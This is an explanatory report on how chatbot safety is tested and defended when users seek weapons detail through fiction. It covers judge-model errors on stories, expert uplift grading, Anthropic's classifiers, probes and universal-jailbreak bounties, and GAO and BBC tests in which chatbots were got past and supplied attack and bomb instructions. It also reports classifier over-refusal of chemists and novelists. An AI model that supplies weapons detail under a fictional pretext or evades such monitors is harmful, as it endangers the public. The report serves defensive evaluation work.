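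The sentences are hard to classify partly because the right label can depend on what comes next. "This is illegal" is a genuine warning if the model then refuses, but performative safety if it then gives instructions. The detectors classified each sentence separately, so they couldn't always use that context. Their scores also measure agreement with mostly machine-made labels, which may be wrong.

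HarmThoughts can help a developer find where a model's reasoning went wrong, but it doesn't grade final answers. A model may use fiction as an excuse in its chain of thought and still refuse, as Yong and Bach found after retraining their model.

### How judge models go wrong

#### Storytelling style

A story can mislead the grader as well as the model. For *Know Thy Judge*, researchers had a language model retell 50 harmful and 50 safe answers as stories. People gave the stories the same labels as the originals, but three of the four automated safety judges missed more of the harmful answers when they were retold as stories.

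| Safety judge | Harmful answers missed: original | Retold as stories | Safe answers flagged: original | Retold as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

HarmBench's misses rose from 6 of the 50 harmful answers to 18. A developer who used it to compare direct requests with stories would have thought the stories safer than they were. The sample is small, with each answer worth two percentage points. But because the retelling changed only the style, the result is good evidence that style alone can mislead a judge.

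Judges can also flag safe answers as unsafe. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) found that one judge flagged nearly all the safe answers to several kinds of role-based request. When people checked 500 answers for *SARSteer* (2025), they found that the judge model had wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe answers because of their subject, and had missed only 3 of 186 unsafe ones. The researchers concluded that their published unsafe-answer rates were upper limits. That may be right for their answers, but a developer can't assume it for stories, because most of the judges in the table were more lenient with them.

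A developer should therefore test a judge specifically on stories. One way is to take answers that experts have graded, retell them as fiction without changing the instructive detail, and see whether the judge's grades change.

#### Missing expertise

A judge model may also miss the details that matter. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at recognising explicit harms such as violence. In weapons fiction, the violence is usually obvious, but the usable step may be an unremarkable sentence about equipment. OpenSafeIntent's grader was also most lenient relative to human graders on dual-use requests.

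*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that four automatic judges did only slightly better than chance when grading answers produced by jailbreaks. The researchers compared the judges' grades with 6,642 human labels, but they collected labels only for answers that another automatic grader had flagged as harmful. This left out most clear refusals, which any judge would get right. The result is a fair warning about difficult answers, but it probably understates how accurate judges are in ordinary use.

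#### Errors that add up

Testing many wordings makes false alarms more serious. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of safe answers, and a tester counts a request as failed if any of 100 attempts gets an unsafe answer. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

A perfectly safe model would then appear to fail on most requests. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, Llama 2 answered each of 50 unchanged requests 100 times. The phrase search flagged at least one answer as unsafe for every request, while the judge model did so for half of them. The researchers found incoherent and unrelated text among the answers.

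Repeated testing is still necessary, but a person should read the answers that decide whether a request has failed. It also helps to have people read a random sample of the answers the judge passed, since checking only flagged answers would never reveal what it missed.

#### Confident nonsense

A technically fluent answer can be wrong, and most graders don't check. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) collected 154 model answers that were meant to be false but plausible, given instead of a refusal. Five existing grading methods counted between 57% and 96% of them as successful jailbreaks, with StrongREJECT the highest. JADES, which agreed best with people in Mu's comparison, counted 79%. Nobody had verified that every answer was wrong, so some of these verdicts may have been correct.

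The researchers' own method splits an answer into steps, checks each step by searching the web, identifies which steps depend on others, and then scores whether a person could follow the whole procedure. It counted 42% of the false answers as successful. On three of four public benchmarks, it rejected 22% to 51% of sampled answers that earlier graders had called successful.

To test whether graders detect steps that are out of order, the researchers scrambled harmless how-to guides so that the instructions no longer worked. Of the guides that each method had accepted in their original order, StrongREJECT changed its verdict on 1.5% and the new method on 61%. The new method also wrongly changed 9.6% of its verdicts when the steps were reordered but still worked.

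Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues intend their method to supplement policy checks. A model that tries to give a weapons procedure and gets it wrong has still broken the policy, and a more capable successor might get it right. Checking a real procedure by web search would also send its details to an outside service, and could produce the corrected version that the policy forbids. For CBRN weapons, the developer should record the violation first and let a small group of experts judge whether the answer would work.

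### Expert review without publishing the answers

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to organise expert review. In this study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, 527 people with little relevant training wrote plans for simulated attacks, some with help from an unreleased model. Two technical experts and two specialists in how attackers operate gave each plan separate scores for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, without knowing whether the writer had used the model. If their scores differed by too much, another expert reviewed the plan.

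The researchers published the scoring rules and the results for each weapon class, but not the plans. A developer can grade fiction similarly. Reviewers mark which kinds of restricted detail appear in a chapter and how complete they are, without copying the detail into their reports. The developer can then publish the number of answers, how often reviewers disagreed with each other, and how often a judge model disagreed with them.

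When researchers keep the answers private, outsiders can't recheck the grades. Some researchers avoid this problem by using less dangerous material. Souly and colleagues chose questions that anyone with internet access could answer well within an hour, so publishing the answers would create little new risk. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) used a public question set with sensitive information removed, and a separate test in which models found mistakes in ordinary laboratory protocols. Such tests are easier to repeat but provide less evidence of how a model handles the most dangerous requests.

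### Detail is not the same as uplift

Expert graders can show that an answer contains accurate, instructive detail, but this doesn't show that the answer would help anyone. Gupta and colleagues measured both. Experts rated between 19% and 69% of the model-assisted plans as expert-level or better, depending on the weapon class, and all four classes exceeded the study's 10% threshold. But the study found material uplift only for radiological weapons. Chemical weapons did not meet its test for uplift, even though they had the highest share of plans rated expert-level or better.

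The researchers looked for uplift by comparing people who had the model with people who had only ordinary internet access. They also had some people write a plan without the model and then revise it with the model. They counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring range, both for new plans and for revised ones. This threshold is demanding, so a model could give some help and still fall below it.

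Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the experts' scores are predictions. Amazon changed the model's training and filters after the study and reports that the revised model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

Graders should therefore record a story's instructive detail separately from its estimated uplift. Developers can use the level of detail to check whether the model followed its policy. Estimating uplift requires evidence about what people can do with the information, and the estimate helps developers decide how strict the policy needs to be.

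### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial of this question. The trial tested whether language models helped 153 people with little laboratory experience complete tasks that together model how scientists make a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked in the laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with safety training but no technical guidance. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group had produced them.

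The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four people with access to models did (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%), a difference that could easily have arisen by chance (P = 0.759). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a large reduction in success to more than a doubling.

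Other results suggest a modest benefit. On one core task, growing cells, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also got further through the intermediate steps in most tasks. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in an analysis designed after the trial and estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

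The trial had too few successes to detect anything but a large effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion at the rate they saw in the internet group. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't mean the models gave no uplift.

The result is also weak evidence about current models. Participants started with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the study ended. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the core tasks, and newer ones may do so less often. Users have had more practice since then, and models can now do much more of the work as agents. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

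Success was easier in the trial than it would be for someone acting alone, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and the models ran without safety classifiers. Participants also asked their questions openly, so the trial measured how much the information helped once a model had supplied it, not how often a fictional framing would obtain it. In the government tests that GAO described, chatbots greatly shortened the planning of attacks. That is compatible with the trial's result, since faster planning doesn't give anyone laboratory skills.

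Repeating the trial with current models would take many more people unless completion rates rose. Researchers would need about 350 participants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6% to 12% at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

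## Protecting and checking a released chatbot

The developer of a released chatbot can add protections around the trained model. Classifiers can block dangerous requests or answers, staff can suspend accounts that keep seeking dangerous material, and the developer can limit some abilities to users whose credentials it has checked. These protections can catch weapons detail that the model would otherwise include in a story, but they can also block novelists and chemists who mean no harm.

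### Checking requests and answers

A request classifier reads the user's message before the model replies. An answer classifier reads the reply, usually while the model is still writing it, and can cut it off.

When someone openly asks for a weapons procedure, the request shows what a full answer would contain. A story request may show much less. Suppose a novelist asks for a chapter about a character named Dunn in his rented basement and doesn't mention technical content. The model might write about the landlord and the fuse box, or it might have Dunn work through a usable weapons procedure. A classifier that checks only the request has to allow both chapters or block both, because the request is the same. A classifier that checks the answer can allow the safe chapter and block the dangerous one.

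A request classifier is still useful, because it can end a dangerous conversation before the model has written anything. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a sample of prompts from a contest in which people tried to defeat the company's safeguards. With safety training alone, about 14% of the prompts got a harmful answer. Adding a request classifier reduced this to 2%. Adding an answer classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%, which means it stopped about three-quarters of the harmful answers that the request classifier had missed.

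The 14% figure is low because many contestants had changed the original questions so much that even a model without safety training gave harmful answers only about 16% of the time. The sample also mixed many kinds of attack, so it doesn't show how much the answer check helps with stories in particular.

Fiction can also mislead an answer classifier. It misled three of the four safety judges tested on retold answers, so the classifier needs the same check on expert-graded stories.

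#### Stopping an answer partway through

Users see a chatbot's reply as the model writes it, so a classifier that checks replies has to flag harmful ones before they are complete. After every token, Anthropic's classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the reply.

To train the classifier, Sharma and colleagues gave it complete answers labelled harmful or harmless and penalised its estimate at every token:

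total penalty = λ × (text-prediction penalty) + Σ −ln(probability given to the correct label at token t).

The sum runs over all the tokens in the answer. The text-prediction term, weighted by λ, is meant to stop the classifier from fitting its training examples too closely. As training went on, the researchers gradually replaced the estimate at each token with the highest estimate so far. This matches how the system works in use, where a stopped reply can't restart. It also increases the penalty for a false alarm near the start of a harmless answer, because the high estimate adds to the penalty at every later token. A war story with an alarming first paragraph could cause this kind of error.

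The classifier also has to stop an answer before the user sees harmful information. Sharma and colleagues tested this on about 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts. If the answer classifier blocked an answer, they cut it off at the point where the classifier would have stopped it. According to a judge model, the text a user would already have seen contained harmful information in 1.17% of all the attempts.

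Even when a classifier stops a response at the right moment, a novelist is left with an unfinished chapter. The classifier therefore works best as a backup for a model that has learned to leave out the method for making the weapon.

### How Anthropic built its classifiers

Anthropic starts with a "constitution", which here means a written list of the kinds of content the classifiers should allow or block. A model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category. Other programs then translate them, paraphrase them or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. The classifiers are language models fine-tuned on the results. When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the list and generate new examples instead of collecting them by hand.

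Including examples generated from the list of allowed content improved jailbreak detection by more than 40%. Sharma and colleagues think this is because the classifiers could better recognise harmless messages, which the researchers used to set the blocking threshold.

Anthropic's published list for chemical weapons allows basic or vague information about them, which is most of what a novel needs. But none of its examples of allowed content is a story about a weapon. An early Claude model learned to refuse all role play, and a classifier could make a similar mistake. A developer should therefore add examples of safe fiction about weapons to the list.

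#### Testing the 2025 system

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype that covered CBRN weapons, and about 183 actively took part. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more competing for rewards of up to $15,000. They were looking for a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the dangerous questions in a subject. None of the 113 reports they submitted described a method that got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One report seemed to succeed, but the researchers traced it to a fault in how they had installed the system, which is a good reason to test the finished product as well as its parts.

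Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many correct steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. Suppose someone has a 95% chance of completing each step with full help from a chatbot, and a 50% chance with partial help. If the safeguards allow full help on 60% of the steps and partial help on the rest, the average chance per step is

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

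If the chance of completing each step falls from 95% to 77%, the chance of finishing a ten-step task falls from about 60% (0.95¹⁰) to 7% (0.77¹⁰). The per-step chances are assumptions, and a real person could recover from some errors by asking more questions. The calculation still shows that safeguards can prevent a good deal of harm without blocking every dangerous answer.

The prototype was far too strict to release because it refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. The researchers then built smaller classifiers for chemical weapons, with a longer list of allowed content. Anthropic reports in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web summary of the research, that these classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%.

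People did better than those prompts in February 2025, when Anthropic gave the public a week to try to get a protected version of Claude to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days, but four participants did by the end, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout and gave participants automatic feedback on the answers they obtained, which a real attacker wouldn't have. Even so, a 4.4% failure rate on a fixed set of prompts doesn't mean that the system can resist people who keep trying new ones.

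### False alarms and computing costs

The 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers raised the share of ordinary Claude.ai conversations that ended in a refusal by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a sample of real traffic, requests averaged about 19,300 tokens and answers about 600, so most of the text the classifiers had to process was in the requests.

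The average refusal rate is low, but chemists face much higher rates. Claude itself refused 3.6% of real chemistry questions from users, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers blocked 1.5% of the questions in a standard chemistry exam, but 26% of those in a graduate-level one. Larger classifiers generally wrongly blocked fewer harmless questions while catching the same share of attacks, so the mistakes were partly due to the smaller classifiers' limited ability in chemistry.

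Thriller writers may face a similar problem, since their harmless requests also resemble dangerous ones. A safety filter has already blocked harmless creative prompts sent to Claude Fable 5. Developers should measure false alarms on safe weapons fiction separately, because such fiction is so rare in ordinary traffic that blocking all of it would hardly change the overall false-alarm rate.

### Reading the request and the answer together

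The 2025 system judged requests and answers separately, so it could miss danger that was clear only when the two were read together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's replacement, an *exchange classifier* that reads the answer alongside the conversation that led to it. This should help with fiction, where a chapter often depends on what the user and the model established several messages earlier.

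Exchange classification used 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers. To reduce this, the researchers screened every exchange with a classifier that needs little compute and sent only the suspicious ones to a better classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first check because they lead to another check, not a refusal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a web summary, compares this to passing a request to a manager.

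In the final version, the cheap screen is a *probe*, a simple formula that reads the hidden states the chatbot calculates anyway while writing. The probe's score at each token is

z = w · a + b,

where a is the list of numbers in the hidden states, and w and b are values learned from labelled examples. A higher z means that the exchange is more likely to be harmful. In training, the researchers averaged the score over 16 tokens, so that a single alarming word would not set it off, which should also help stories full of violent vocabulary. When the probe flags an exchange, a separate classifier reads it too, and the system combines their scores:

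z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

The combination worked better than either one alone, probably because the two tended to make different mistakes. Since role play can weaken the harm signal at the start of a reply, a probe that monitors the whole answer should be more likely to catch a dangerous story.

Cunningham and colleagues asked people to attack each version with eight questions about CBRN weapons. They counted a serious failure when one attack got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

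| System | Computing cost, with the older pair as 100 | Serious failures found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the lower cost. Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running the model. The probe passes only about 5.5% of traffic to the more expensive classifier.

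The improvement in refusals is smaller than the 87% fall reported in Anthropic's summary. That figure compares a rate of 0.05% with 0.38% from the 2025 study. When measured alongside the new systems, the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, so the like-for-like fall is about a third. The final version also refused slightly more than the two versions before it.

The evidence that the final system is harder to defeat is promising but limited. Testers found 14 failures in the two systems together. If the final system were no more robust than the older pair, and failures occurred at random, testers would still find at most one failure in 198,000 attempts about 15% of the time. The versions also protected different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests. No contestant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version without the probe,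 but expert testers outside the contest did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### Watching accounts and vetting users

Even a classifier that rarely flags harmless messages can be wrong about most of the messages it flags, because dangerous requests are so rare. Suppose 1 in every 100,000 messages seeks weapons detail, and a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. In 10 million messages, it would flag 95 dangerous ones and about 5,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. Stopping one answer because of a flag is a minor inconvenience to a harmless user, but suspending their account could make them lose months of work.

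Repeated flags are better evidence than a single flag, but false alarms aren't spread randomly across users. If they were, someone who sent 200 harmless messages would have only about a 1 in 6,500 chance of being flagged three or more times. A toxicologist, or a novelist working on a thriller about a chemical attack, may set off the same classifier every day for a month. Before suspending an account, a developer should have someone read the flagged conversations and check whether the user kept asking for instructive detail after getting a good scene without it.

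Account monitoring can also reveal weaknesses in the classifiers. After its public trial, Anthropic suggested that it could watch for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, investigate them more closely, and update the classifiers if a user had found a weakness. A person developing a jailbreak usually fails many times before succeeding, and the account's history can show a pattern even if each failed attempt may look minor alone.

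Suspending an account mostly slows people down, because a suspended user may be able to open another, and a careful user can spread attempts over several accounts. Developers of open-weight models have even less control, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without the developer's classifiers or account checks. The main protection left is then the model's own refusal training, which users can also weaken with further training.

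A developer can relax the safeguards for vetted experts, as OpenAI does with GPT-6 Rosalind Research. Checking someone's identity and employer gives the developer far better evidence than a user's claim in a prompt to be a vaccine researcher. The approval should cover only the subjects the person works on, since a virologist has no professional need for help with explosives. The developer still has to monitor approved accounts, because an outsider could steal one and an approved user could misuse their own.

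### The government's covert tests

In spring 2026, GAO covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, whereas most published safety tests examine a model or a classifier under a developer's supervision. The results, published in November, show that each chatbot gave feasible information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack in less than 12 hours. GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check whether the information was viable. It cautions that the time could vary with the subject and the user's experience.

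GAO's prompts triggered safeguards on every platform, including refusals, removal of information and account suspensions, but GAO got past them. A developer therefore can't count a triggered safeguard as a success without checking what the user obtained afterwards. If a chatbot refuses a request and then treats the next version of it as a new request, the refusal may only delay the user. Safeguards triggered earlier in the conversation or on the account should make later checks stricter.

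The speed of the results is good evidence that these products could save a planner time in spring 2026, even though the information was not new, as critics of strict rules might point out. To measure how much time they save, researchers would need to compare chatbot users with similar people working without chatbots.

The tests also can't measure how often a platform fails. GAO's table records only whether each platform provided usable information, so a platform that failed once in ten attempts would get the same mark as one that failed once in ten thousand. The four positive results show that determined testers could get past the safeguards of four widely used products, but not which product was safest or how often an ordinary user would see such an answer.

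GAO says only that it used common techniques, so its results can't be attributed to fictional framing. They probably also reveal little about Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, because the published tests of those classifiers concern CBRN weapons and none of GAO's four cases did. The constitution for chemical weapons leaves conventional bombs to other safeguards because a narrower classifier raises fewer false alarms. A company's strictest protection does not necessarily cover every weapon, although a user may easily assume it does.

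### The BBC investigation

On 8 December 2026, news outlets reported on a BBC investigation that also tested whether chatbots' instructions worked. In April, according to Faisal (2026) in *BBC Investigation*, versions of Grok and Gemini gave the broadcaster detailed instructions for an explosive device. A licensed specialist then built the device from the instructions and detonated it at a controlled site.

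The device worked, so the instructions can't have been the confident nonsense that graders often mistake for dangerous help. But a specialist can notice an error or fill a gap without thinking about it, so a beginner might still have failed, as most beginners did in the laboratory trial.

The BBC tried the techniques again four months later, and most of the models it tested refused. In October, the AI safety organisation FAR.AI used similar techniques and got detailed information from many models, again including versions of Grok and Gemini.

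Several explanations fit these results. The companies may have fixed the problem and then broken it again, or they may have blocked the BBC's particular wording and left similar wordings open. FAR.AI may also have tested different versions of the models or made more attempts. To tell these explanations apart, someone would need to send the April and October prompts to the same model versions, the same number of times each. Developers can do this privately if the testers share their records.

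*AI Chatbots Gave BBC Bomb-Making Instructions* (2026), a report by the news site Reporteri, explains that the BBC withheld its methods for safety reasons, so readers can't tell whether they involved a story or a hypothetical. The methods were already publicly available, which makes the failures more worrying because someone else could find them. The investigation is no basis for ranking companies, because a few journalists looking for failures will report the ones they find.

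Google replied that its models go through strict safety testing before release, which may well be true but doesn't explain why the tests missed this failure. The company behind Grok did not respond to requests for comment. The British government told the BBC that it expects online platforms to take strong measures to stop people from manipulating their systems for illegal purposes. Safety researchers want governments to go further and agree on minimum standards.

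### Using the findings to improve the chatbot

When an outside tester reports a failure, the developer first needs a full record of it, including the conversation, the model version and any safeguards that were triggered. Only a small group should have access to the record, since it may contain a working jailbreak and a weapons procedure.

The developer can then find out which protections need repair by replaying the conversation without the classifiers and testing the classifiers on the finished answer. If a chatbot put usable instructions into a short story, the model failed by writing them and the answer classifier failed by letting them through. The request classifier may have worked as well as it could, if the request gave no sign of what the story would contain.

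Updating a classifier is usually faster than retraining the chatbot. With Anthropic's method, the developer can revise the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifier without changing the chatbot. But if the developer stops there, the chatbot will still give the instructions whenever the classifier misses them. The developer should also add the failure to the chatbot's next round of training, matched with direct requests and harmless stories as before.

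Training on the reported conversation alone probably won't be enough. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on successful attacks in one setting, such as ordinary text, didn't reliably protect it in another, such as computer code. The same could happen between genres of fiction, so testers should again use wordings and genres kept out of training.

People checking a repair also need to test it enough times. Suppose a certain kind of story drew instructive detail from the old model 10% of the time. If the repair did nothing, 20 independent attempts would all produce safe answers about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Getting that chance below 1% would take 44 attempts. A journalist who tries a prompt a few times after an update and gets only refusals has learned very little about whether the repair worked.

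Developers should also use false alarms in training. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues reduced false alarms by adding wrongly blocked subjects to the list of allowed content and retraining the classifier. If a novelist complains that the chatbot stopped a harmless scene, the developer can add similar scenes to the list, retrain the classifier and check that it now allows them.

Sharma and colleagues also recommend keeping tests for old weaknesses, because a new system can be better overall but worse against one type of attack. A developer should rerun these tests, along with a new set of harmless stories, whenever it changes the model, the classifiers or the chatbot's instructions. If the chatbot no longer gives unsafe answers but refuses to write about Dunn's basement at all, the repair has made it too restrictive.
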